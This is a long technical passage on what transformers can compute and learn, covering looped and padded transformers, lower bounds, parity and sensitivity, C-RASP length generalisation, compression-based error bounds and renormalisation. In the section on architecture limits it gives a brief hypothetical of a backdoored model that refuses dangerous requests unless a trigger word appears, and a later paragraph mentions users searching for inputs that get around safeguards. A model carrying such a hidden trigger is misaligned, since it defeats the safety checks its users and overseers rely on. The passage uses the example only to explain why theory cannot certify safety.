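Adding layers also adds serial steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study *looped* transformers, which repeat a block of middle layers more often for longer inputs. They prove that, for an input of length n, about log n repetitions are enough to do anything a finite automaton can do and to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Their proofs assume average hard attention and numerical precision with a number of bits proportional to log n.

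Logarithmic depth is enough because partial results can be combined in pairs. Two successive swaps of the cups amount to a single rearrangement, so the first round can merge neighbouring swaps, the second can merge the results, and 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. In a graph, each round joins pairs of known paths, which doubles the length of path the network can detect. The same weights work for every input length, whereas an earlier construction by Liu and colleagues needed different weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal make this possible by showing that seven layers can divide small whole numbers with remainder, so the network can compute, at each position, where the required partial result is stored.

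A looped transformer with a fixed number of repetitions is a special case of an ordinary transformer, so the result also shows what input lengths an ordinary transformer of a given depth can handle. With suitable weights, a 32-layer transformer can handle automaton tasks on strings of up to 107 tokens and connectivity on graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures are about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion points. Four extra layers double the string length, and two double the number of points in the graph. Longer inputs may also be possible. In the paper's experiments, the depth needed to train a network successfully on automaton tasks closely matched the theory.

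Adding depth is more efficient than adding width or chain-of-thought tokens. Under the usual conjectures, a fixed-depth transformer would need either a width that grows faster than any polynomial or a chain of thought whose length grows faster than logarithmically to do the same tasks.

### Padding and pause tokens

Adding meaningless tokens such as "..." to the input gives a transformer more positions at which to compute. London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that, with polynomially many of these tokens, softmax transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰ at constant precision and exactly those in TC⁰ at logarithmic precision. The length of the vectors only needs to grow with log n, whereas the exact results without padding required polynomial growth.

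In the construction, each pause token stands for a gate or a wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies the values of earlier gates to the wires, and the next combines those values at each new gate, so two layers simulate one layer of the circuit. The pause tokens add parallel workspace but no serial steps. At constant precision, no amount of padding lets a transformer compute parity at every length, because parity is outside AC⁰.

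London and Kanade also prove that padding increases what transformers can compute at constant precision. Without padding, a circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of the input length n can simulate the transformer, and AC⁰ contains functions that need larger circuits. This proof allows different weights for each input length. When an efficient procedure must generate the weights, they prove a gain only for a fixed number of layers and with more than polynomially many pause tokens.

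Experimental results are mixed on whether models use the extra workspace. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Other two-layer constructions for parity exist, so the difficulty may lie in training. They also report that Goyal and colleagues improved a model's results on language and mathematics tests by pre-training it with up to 50 pause tokens. However, Lanham and colleagues found that a model's performance fell when they replaced its chain of thought with dots at test time.

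Padding and looping can be combined. Let TCᵈ be the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that padded transformers whose depth grows at the same rate solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. Allowing any power d gives NC, the problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time (log n)ᵈ. These transformers are probably less powerful than those that use a chain of thought, but they can process all the padding in parallel instead of generating tokens one at a time. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold across types of attention and model widths, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own index. Results for transformers without padding are much more sensitive to these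 choices.

### Recurrent layers and rewritable text

A recurrent layer carries a state from each position to the next, so it performs n dependent updates in one pass. With a suitable non-linear update, it can track the five cups. State-space layers, a newer type, use a linear update such as hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. This lets a machine compute all the states in parallel, which makes these layers faster to train.

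The same property can bring back the one-pass limit. After two steps, h₂ = b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂a₁h₀, and after n steps the state is still a sum of products. TC⁰ circuits can add and multiply n numbers, so a fixed number of these layers stays within TC⁰ if the arithmetic is exact and each multiplier is a single number that depends only on the current input. Such a layer can still compute parity. If h₀ = 1, every bₜ is 0, and aₜ is −1 when the input is 1 and 1 when it is 0, the final state is −1 when the number of ones is odd. If the multipliers can be full matrices, one layer can track the cups by multiplying matrices that rearrange five objects, which takes it beyond TC⁰ unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

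Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over several rounds, raise a similar issue. In *LED* (2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues prove that models which never revise a token stay within TC⁰ when they take logarithmically many steps and fill in blocks of constant size. Models that can rewrite tokens can solve every problem in NC¹ with a workspace of constant size, but this result allows them polynomially many revisions. They therefore have less space for text but far more computing time than the models that never revise.

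### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

Most of the limits on serial computation described so far depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit without such assumptions. It applies to transformers that generate text, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

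The task is to look up values in a chain of tables. For example, a prompt lists a table g, then a table f, and then asks for g(f(3)). If f sends 3 to 7 and g sends 7 to 2, the answer is 2. In a single layer, the final position has to read from both tables at once, before the model has computed the 7 that it needs to look up in g. A second layer solves this problem, and so does writing down "7" first. The formal task chains L functions in this way, and each function after the first also takes a number from the query as input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use, so a table's tokens have no access to the information that determines which entry the model will need.

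Chen and colleagues measure a transformer's width as Hdp, the number of attention heads (H) times the length of each head's vectors (d) times the bits per number (p). They prove that L layers cannot do the task if the width is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), which is n^(1/16) for one layer and n^(1/256) for two. A width that grows only as a power of log n is enough for L + 1 layers, or for a single layer that writes L intermediate tokens. This was the first proof of a benefit from chain of thought that doesn't rely on a complexity conjecture.

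The proof treats the parts of the prompt as players who exchange messages, with one round for each layer. A player can do any amount of computation on what it knows, but the width limits how many bits it receives. Chen and colleagues construct, round by round, a large set of tables that all lead to the same messages. The final position therefore receives the same messages for two tables with different correct answers, so the transformer must get at least one wrong. Because the argument relies only on the number of bits exchanged, it doesn't need to show that any function is hard to compute, which is the obstacle in circuit complexity. The proof does require that earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. A comparable bound for transformers without this restriction would imply a major advance on threshold circuits.

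*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) extends a weaker form of the bound to a more general look-up task that shallow quantum circuits can solve.

The bound is far too weak to apply to a practical model. A layer with 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number has a width of 65,536, or 2¹⁶. Even for a single layer of this width, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens.

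*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that the length of a chain of thought for repeated composition must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the problem's size. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Bavandpour and colleagues have since derived lower bounds on chain-of-thought length for a range of other algorithmic problems. These bounds could show that a model's token budget is too small for a task, provided the constants are known and the model fits the assumptions.

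### What the limits still exclude for reasoning models

An upper bound rules out fewer problems as a model is allowed to write more tokens. With polynomially many tokens, it rules out only problems outside P, such as perfect play in chess on boards of any size, which takes exponential time. No efficient computer program can solve these problems either, so the limit is no longer specific to transformers. With unlimited tokens and growing precision, only uncomputable problems are ruled out. No general method can then decide from the weights and the prompt whether a model will ever finish, because such a method would solve the halting problem for Turing machines.

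It is also unclear which row of the table applies to a particular model. The theorems concern how the number of tokens grows with the input length n, and a single token count does not determine a growth rate. For example, if a model writes 30,000 tokens in response to a 1,000-token prompt, that count is 30n, about n^1.5 and about 3,000 log₂ n.

The earlier limit still applies to each individual token, which a log-precision transformer computes within TC⁰. Any computation that needs more serial steps therefore has to pass through the written text. A reader can see every intermediate result that the model carries forward this way, but may not be able to understand it. In the simulation of a Turing machine, each token is a code for a state, a symbol and a move, and the proof would work equally well if the codes were ordinary English words.

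## From a limit on the architecture to one trained network

A bound on an architecture class holds for every setting of the weights, including the random weights before training, so it cannot be used to distinguish a safe network from an unsafe one of the same design. For example, the two-bit network with the weight −2 and its near-copy with −1 compute different functions, but the same class bounds hold for both.

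A limit on the class does not rule out harmful behaviour, which can be very simple to compute. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests except when the prompt contains a certain word. Detecting the word takes only a check at each position and one OR gate to combine the results.

### Fixed context windows

A real transformer has a fixed context window, such as the 256,000 tokens Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. A large enough circuit can store the answer to every input up to a fixed length, so every function restricted to 256,000 tokens is in both AC⁰ and TC⁰. Taken literally, a theorem that only places transformers in such a class therefore doesn't rule out any function for a deployed model.

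This objection doesn't show that the model can do the excluded tasks, because a table of all the answers would be far too large to store. A counting argument gives a limit that holds at a fixed length. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so networks of that design can compute at most 2 to the power of 1.28 × 10¹¹ different functions. There are 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰ yes-or-no functions of 40 bits, and 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹², so no network of that design can compute any of almost all these functions. But the argument doesn't show which ones are excluded, and parity isn't among them, since a small network can compute it on 40 bits. Excluding a particular task at a particular length takes a theorem with explicit constants. The theorem by Chen and colleagues on chained look-ups has them, but for a layer of realistic width it only starts to apply at 2²⁵⁶ tokens.

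### Mastery on a tree of concepts

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies the same task with both proofs and trained networks. Knowledge tracing means estimating which concepts a student has mastered. Here the concepts form a tree. Each concept above the leaves has three prerequisites, and a student masters it after mastering at least two of them. The task is to determine, from which leaves the student has mastered, whether the student has mastered the concept at the top.

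If the nine leaves are in the groups 110, 110 and 000, the student masters the first two intermediate concepts and therefore the top one. If the groups are 111, 100 and 000, the student has again mastered four leaves but only one intermediate concept, and therefore not the top one. The number of ones is a useful clue but doesn't determine the answer.

A tree with n leaves has log₃ n levels, and a small fixed circuit can compute each majority of three, so the task is in NC¹. It is not known whether a log-precision transformer can do it at every length. If the task lies outside L-uniform TC⁰, no such transformer can, but proving that it does would separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

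Liu and colleagues prove an unconditional result only for *monotone* threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates and no negative weights. Changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output of such a circuit from 1 to 0. This restriction is natural here because mastering another prerequisite shouldn't make a student less ready. Older theorems by Yao and by Håstad and Goldmann show that, for every depth t, some function has a small formula with t alternating layers of AND and OR, but needs exponentially many gates in a monotone threshold circuit with one layer fewer. A majority of three acts as an AND gate if its third input is 0 and as an OR gate if it is 1, so the result extends to trees of majorities. Transformers use negative weights, so the result does not apply to them, and general threshold circuits can compute the same functions with much less depth.

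The experiments used four-layer transformers with about 794,000 weights, trained on 20,000 random examples for each tree size. The baseline was a small network whose only input was the fraction of leaves that were 1. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples from the same distribution.

| Leaves | Fraction of ones only | Transformer | Transformer with group markers | With markers and intermediate answers |
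|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 99.96 |
| 81 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 99.36 |
| 243 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| 729 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 |

The plain transformer did no better than the network that received only the fraction of ones. Shuffling the leaves of the test examples while keeping the original answers changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so it was apparently not using the tree. Adding tokens that marked the end of each group made no difference. The transformer learned the task only when the training loss also rewarded correct answers for the intermediate concepts, and then only for the smaller trees. Shuffling the leaves then lowered its accuracy by 28 points for trees with 27 leaves and 33 points for trees with 81.

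The last two columns compare transformers with the same layers and the same inputs. For 27 leaves, weights that solve the task almost perfectly existed in both cases, and only the loss determined whether training reached them. Complexity classes cannot explain this difference. The failure at 729 leaves is harder to interpret because the optimisation, the size of the network or the training budget could have caused it.

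### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity shows the same gap between what an architecture can express and what training finds, because trained transformers struggle with it on long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to the function's *average sensitivity*. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer, and average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n.

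Parity has average sensitivity n, the highest possible, because every flip changes the answer. A function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Majority is in between. On four bits, a flip changes majority's output only if it moves the number of ones between two and three. Each of the six strings with two ones has two such flips, and each of the four strings with three ones has three, so the average is 24/16 = 1.5. For long strings, the average sensitivity of majority grows like √n.

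To amplify the effect of a single bit, a transformer can use large weights or layer normalisation, which divides a vector's entries by their standard deviation and so magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that

K × (average of B²) ≥ S / √(n log n) − H/n

Here S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, K grows with the size of the weights, and B is roughly the product of the largest magnifications in each layer. For parity, the first term on the right is about 5 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000 bits, so either the weights or the magnification must keep growing with length. For majority, the term is below 1 at both lengths and shrinks slowly as length increases.

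Strong amplification makes the network fragile. Their second theorem concerns *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. Suppose a transformer computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, and its vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as it has layers. Then its sharpness on long enough strings is close to 1 or higher, however small the move. A network that output 0 for every string would have an average squared error of 1. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute something much less sensitive. Gradient descent has to land almost exactly on such a point, because a tiny deviation that does no harm on short strings ruins the answer on longer ones.

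Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. During training on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness shot up. They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of ten bits and had them predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and transformers trained to compute the completed functions had flatter minima.

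This theory also explains why written reasoning helps with parity, even though a single pass can compute it in principle. When a model writes the running parity after each bit, the sensitivity of each step stays constant, and sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* adds multiplication and finding the median to the list of highly sensitive tasks in TC⁰.

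The theorems describe the limit of very long strings and do not give a length at which training must fail. They cover encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and leave open whether the same limits apply to text-generating transformers. They also describe the loss around a solution, not the path training takes to reach it.

### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer that simulates a finite automaton needs a *shortcut*, a way to compute the state after n steps with far fewer than n layers. One example is merging neighbouring steps in pairs, which looped transformers can do. Such shortcuts are exact, unlike the rule of thumb that the knowledge-tracing transformers learned.

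Exact shortcuts can still be hard to learn. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 states that any finite automaton can be built from simple groups, which include the two-state counter for parity, and flip-flops, which are memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A simple version of the flip-flop task uses strings of a, b and e, where e means "no change", and asks whether the last letter other than e is b. One attention head could solve this by finding the most recent letter that isn't e. Transformers nevertheless make persistent errors on flip-flops, while recurrent networks learn them easily. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, conclude that the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition doesn't predict which automata a transformer will learn to simulate on longer inputs.

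### Counting programs and longer inputs

*Length generalisation* means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. The most successful theory of it uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program computes values at each position of a string. It can check which token is at that position, combine true-or-false values, count the positions so far at which a condition holds, and add, subtract or compare counts. The value at the last position is the program's answer.

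For example, a program can check whether brackets match. At each position it counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks the position as bad if there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if the two counts are equal at the end and the number of bad positions is zero. In "())(", the final counts are equal, but the third position is bad, so the program rejects the string.

Parity has no C-RASP program. The language can compare counts but has no operation for testing whether a count is even, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that its operations cannot be combined to do so. The flip-flop task has no program either. Both results hold even if programs can also use the positional information that the theory allows, namely a token's distance to nearby tokens and repeating patterns of positions.

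They also prove a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner takes the transformers with a context window of n tokens that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score, which adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program computes the target function, then for every n above some threshold N₀, the chosen transformer gives the right output on every input of up to n tokens.

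The proof works because the target function has a solution with a bounded score at every length, and transformers below any given score implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long. Real training uses only a sample of the short inputs and doesn't minimise this score. The theorem also gives no value for N₀. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for an extended language, C*-RASP, but that guarantee also relies on an idealised learner.

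Huang and colleagues show that some tasks fall outside the theory by splitting the input in half. For any function the guarantee covers, about log n bits of information from the first half are enough to compute every activation in the second half. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires the whole first half, so the guarantee does not cover this task. Nor does it cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. A transformer may be able to do such a task at any one length, but *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that longer inputs would then require a larger model or larger weights, and that training that favours simple solutions is unlikely to find such solutions.

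The predictions have held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Across eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages that finite automata can recognise, the transformers generalised on tasks for which a C-RASP program existed and did poorly on the rest. All these tasks are in TC⁰, so circuit complexity would not have separated the two groups.

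Yang and colleagues then found an algorithm that decides whether a language recognised by a finite automaton has a C-RASP program. It runs in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the automaton. They tested it on 125 languages with small GPT-2-style models, again training on strings of up to 50 tokens but testing on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near 100% for languages with a program and fell quickly for the others. Transformers generalise very differently on strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" than on similar strings built from "ab" and "aabb", and earlier theories couldn't explain why.

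These experiments test whether training can produce a network that generalises. For each language, the researchers considered only model settings that gave perfect accuracy on short strings, and chose those that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initialisations until five runs succeeded on short strings, and their main figure shows the best of these runs. A C-RASP program for a task is therefore good evidence that training can produce a network that generalises on it, but someone who already has a trained network still has to check whether it does.

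### How many examples the theory requires

A variant of parity, restricted to strings with at most k ones, raises the finite-context objection again. A C-RASP program can recognise an even count in these strings by listing the cases: 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise on this task for every k. But Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, report that transformers fail even for moderate values such as k = 50.

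Both can be true if the threshold N₀ is enormous. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues had proved that no algorithm can compute, from the size of a C-RASP program alone, how long the training strings must be. Zetzsche and colleagues therefore study two restricted versions of the language, one in which programs cannot subtract counts and one in which they cannot count positions that themselves depend on counts. For both, they prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the program, whereas the previous bound was the exponential of an exponential.

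The proof compresses repetitions, so a thousand a's become one "a" and the number 1,000 in binary. If two programs of limited size compute different functions, they disagree on some string whose compressed form is short. A learner given the right answers for all strings with short compressed forms can therefore rule out every wrong program of that size.

Tasks that look alike can need programs of very different sizes. A program that checks for more than k ones has size about log k, because it only has to store the number k, so the bound on the number of examples is polynomial in k. The program for parity lists about k/2 cases, so the bound for parity is exponential in k. This fits the experiments, in which transformers generalised almost perfectly on the counting task but not on bounded parity. However, an upper bound doesn't prove that parity needs that many examples. The learner in the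 proof also tries every program up to a given size, which is very different from gradient descent.

### A bound from the compressed size of the weights

Another approach ignores the task and measures the complexity of the trained network itself. Suppose someone fixes a code for networks before seeing the training data, and the trained weights compress to C bits under this code. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source and the loss on each is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

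true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The true error is the average loss on new examples from the same source. The proof has three steps:

1. For a single network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the true error exceeding the training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²).
2. Training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all networks at once. Each network gets a share of the permitted failure probability δ, equal to δ × 2⁻ᶜ for a network with a code of C bits. In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ.
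3. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2⁻ᶜ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

If a network compresses to one million bits and is trained on 100 million examples, then for δ = 0.01 the numerator is 693,147 + 4.6. Dividing by 200 million and taking the square root gives about 0.059. If the network's training error is 3%, its true error is at most 8.9%, with 99% confidence.

The code must not depend on the training data. Otherwise, someone could assign the one-bit codeword "0" to the trained network, and the formula would give a tiny but meaningless gap. Compression also has to be substantial. Without it, the 8 billion 16-bit weights in the earlier example take up 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, and the gap falls below 1 only with more than 44 billion independent examples. Reducing the gap to 0.05 takes about 18 trillion.

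The length of a network's code can also guide training. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) minimised the bits needed to encode the network plus the bits needed to encode the data given its predictions. They started from small recurrent networks that solved formal-language tasks perfectly and modified them with a genetic algorithm, because code length has no gradient to follow. One task was to predict strings of a's followed by equally many b's. The perfect network took 139 bits, and the search kept a network of that length. With a standard penalty on squared weights in place of code length, the search ended with a 600-bit network whose cross-entropy on test strings was 11% above the optimum.

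On a harder task with two kinds of brackets, the code-length objective shrank the network from 579 to 327 bits, but its test cross-entropy ended 2% above the optimum. Short descriptions therefore usually but not always favoured exact solutions in these experiments. The error bound is too coarse to show this advantage. For a 139-bit network and 10,000 examples, it allows a gap of 7 percentage points even if the network never makes a mistake.

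### Published bounds for language models

The usual loss for language models, cross-entropy, has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution sets a limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share for the uniform part, no token has a probability below 0.000002, so the loss never exceeds about 19 bits. The gap grows by a factor of about 19, from 0.059 to about 1.1 bits.

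The other difficulty is deciding what counts as an independent example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds for language models that rule anything out, including for models with more than 800 million weights. To compress the models enough, the researchers restricted training to a small set of directions in weight space and added a second, non-linear form of compression. The bounds were better for larger models.

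These bounds treat whole documents as the examples. A training set has far fewer documents than tokens, so n is small and the models must be compressed drastically. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that these bounds were informative only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. It treats tokens as the examples instead, and reports informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. In the formula above, going from a million examples to a billion would cut the gap for a one-million-bit network from 0.59 to 0.019. But the formula assumes independent examples, and tokens depend on the ones before them, so it doesn't apply to them without modification.

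Both papers bound the loss of a compressed model. The stand-in method of Bazinet and colleagues is one way to extend such a bound to the original network.

### When the inputs change

All these bounds concern an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. The five-bit network that fails only on 11111 has an error of about 3% on random strings, but it fails every time for someone who sends only that string. A user trying to get around a language model's safeguards likewise looks for inputs on which it fails.

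An error bound can be adjusted for a limited change in the source of inputs. If no input is more than r times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the new error is at most r times the old bound. For the 8.9% bound above, r = 2 gives 17.8%, and any r above about 11 gives more than 100%. It is hard to estimate r for prompts that people haven't written yet. For a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and used on strings of 150, no finite r exists, because the longer strings had probability zero in training.

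## Renormalisation and the idea that layers discard detail

One popular account of deep networks is that each layer discards some detail of its input and passes on what matters, so that an image classifier represents first pixels, then edges, then objects. Physicists have a precise method for discarding detail, called *renormalisation*. They replace a description of a system with a coarser one that has fewer variables, rescale it so that it resembles the original, and repeat, recording how the parameters change. Several researchers have argued that deep networks do something equivalent.

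### A chain of spins

The simplest example is a long row of *spins*, each of which is +1 or −1. This is the one-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and a single number K, the coupling, sets how strongly. The probability of a configuration is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + …)

For K = 1, two neighbours agree about 88% of the time.

To coarse-grain the chain, a physicist adds up the probabilities for both values of every second spin, which leaves a distribution over the other spins. The spin s₂ appears only in the terms K s₂(s₁ + s₃). Adding the contributions of s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ are equal and 2 if they differ, where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. A direct coupling K' between s₁ and s₃, together with a constant factor A, reproduces both values if

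A exp(K') = 2 cosh 2K and A exp(−K') = 2

Dividing the first equation by the second gives exp(2K') = cosh 2K. Since tanh K' = (exp(2K') − 1) / (exp(2K') + 1), it follows that

tanh K' = (cosh 2K − 1) / (cosh 2K + 1) = (tanh K)²

The remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling. The step squares tanh K because, in a long chain, tanh K is the average product of two neighbouring spins, and the new neighbours used to be two places apart.

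If K = 1, then tanh K is about 0.762 and its square is 0.580, so K' is about 0.66. Three more steps reduce the coupling to 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.013. By then the remaining spins are 16 places apart in the original chain, and two neighbours agree only 50.6% of the time.

This sequence of parameter values is called the *flow*. A *fixed point* is a value that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has fixed points at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and at infinite K, where all the spins are aligned. The flow from any finite K leads to K = 0.

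A quantity is *relevant* at a fixed point if repeated coarse-graining makes it grow, and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. Near K = 0, the coupling is irrelevant because each step roughly squares it, taking 0.1 to about 0.01. Near infinite K, the departure from perfect agreement, 1 − tanh K, is relevant because each step roughly doubles it. Starting from K = 5, it grows from 0.00009 to about 0.09 in ten steps.

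*Universality* means that systems with different details flow to the same fixed point and so behave alike on large scales. A chain that starts at K = 2, where neighbours agree 98% of the time, has a coupling of 0.96 after three steps. From then on it follows almost the same path as the chain that started at K = 1.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) give an example closer to machine learning (Rolnick is also an author of the published version). They consider random images whose probability depends on the squared brightness with coefficient x₀, the squared slope of the brightness with coefficient x₁, the squared curvature with coefficient x₂, and so on. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with a rescaled average multiplies xᵢ by b²⁻²ⁱ. With b = 2, each step quadruples x₀, leaves x₁ unchanged and divides x₂ by four, so after five steps x₂ is 1,024 times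 smaller. A network therefore needs only the first few coefficients to tell apart classes of such images at large scales.

The coarse-graining rule determines what information survives, so choosing a rule requires first deciding what to keep. For example, if +1 and −1 stand for the bits 0 and 1, the parity of a string corresponds to the product of its spins. The method above keeps every second spin. When the spins are independent fair coin tosses, the ones it keeps give no information about the product of them all, so the first step destroys the parity. A rule that replaced each pair of spins with their product would preserve the parity at every step.

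### Restricted Boltzmann machines as coarse-graining

In a two-dimensional grid, summing over some of the spins creates new couplings between distant spins and among larger groups, and physicists generally have to approximate. Kadanoff's *variational* method introduces a smaller set of coarse-grained spins, h, and a function T(v, h) with adjustable parameters that ties them to the original spins, v. If the probability of v is proportional to exp(−H(v)), where H is the energy, the energy H' of the coarse-grained spins is defined by

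exp(−H'(h)) = Σᵥ exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

The physicist adjusts the parameters to make the *free energies* of the two descriptions as close as possible. The free energy is −ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−energy) over all configurations.

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) relate this method to an early kind of deep network built by stacking *restricted Boltzmann machines*. Each machine has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, all binary. Its energy E(v, h) has one term for each unit and one for each pair of a visible and a hidden unit, and the probability of a joint configuration is proportional to exp(−E(v, h)). Training uses no labels. It adjusts the weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is cross-entropy minus entropy, between the distribution of the data and that of the visible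 units. The hidden values that the trained machine assigns to the data are then used to train the next machine in the stack.

The mapping consists of one equation:

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

Putting this into Kadanoff's formula cancels H(v) and leaves Σᵥ exp(−E(v, h)). This sum is proportional to the machine's probability of the hidden values h, so the hidden units correspond to the coarse-grained spins.

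| Kadanoff's method | Stacked restricted Boltzmann machines |
|---|---|
| original spins | visible units |
| coarse-grained spins | hidden units |
| T(v, h) | H(v) − E(v, h) |
| energy of the coarse-grained spins | energy describing the hidden units |
| next coarse-graining step | next machine in the stack |
| minimise the difference in free energy | minimise the KL divergence |

The substitution works for any weights, including random ones, because it simply defines T. The mapping is exact in the stronger sense that Mehta and Schwab intend only under the *trace condition*:

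Σₕ exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v

In that case Σₕ exp(−E(v, h)) equals exp(−H(v)), so the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly, and exp(T(v, h)) is the probability of the hidden values given the visible ones. Real machines and practical renormalisation schemes only approximate this. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the two approximations differ, because the methods minimise different quantities.

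Mehta and Schwab illustrate the mapping with a stack of layers for the spin chain. The units of two adjacent layers form a zigzag chain, and summing over the lower layer gives the upper layer the coupling K'. Starting from K = 1, the weights between successive layers are 1, 0.66, 0.35 and so on. Mehta and Schwab took these weights from the known solution, without training a network. They note as a shortcoming that the construction contains no information about half of the visible spins.

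### The dispute over the mapping

Lin and Tegmark objected that a coarse-graining step can preserve the free energy without reproducing the data distribution. A small case of their counterexample starts with one fair visible spin, for which H = 0 at both values and Z = 2. A hidden spin is then added, with exp(−E) equal to 3/4 whenever the visible spin is +1 and 1/4 whenever it is −1. The weights of the four joint configurations sum to 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but the visible spin is now +1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

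Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreeing that preserving the free energy is not enough. They pointed out that the counterexample violates the trace condition, which their mapping requires. In the case above, the sums over the hidden spin are 3/2 and 1/2 instead of 1. They blamed part of the misunderstanding on a misprint in their original paper, which presented the trace condition and equality of free energies as equivalent, although the trace condition implies equal free energies and not the reverse. They also quoted a 1976 warning from Kadanoff and colleagues that a good match in free energy does not guarantee accurate values for its derivatives, which include most of the quantities physicists care about.

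The reply is correct on this point, but Lin and Tegmark answered in a revised version of their paper that the trace condition is not enough for renormalisation either. Two systems that do not interact satisfy it trivially, so one could count as a renormalised version of the other. The condition only requires exp(T) to be a probability distribution over h for each v. Setting h by the majority in each block of spins meets this requirement, but so does setting it by coin tosses that ignore the spins.

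Their broader objection is that renormalisation starts from a decision about which features matter, such as a magnet's average magnetisation, whereas a restricted Boltzmann machine trained on unlabelled data is not told which features matter. They conclude that renormalisation is a special case of supervised learning, in which labels determine what to keep. For example, someone who wants to predict whether a liquid will burn a finger needs little more than the liquid's temperature, and can ignore the positions of some 10²³ particles. They allow one exception, a method for quantum systems called MERA, which fits a wavefunction without labels but whose network structure guarantees that the result can be read as a renormalisation flow.

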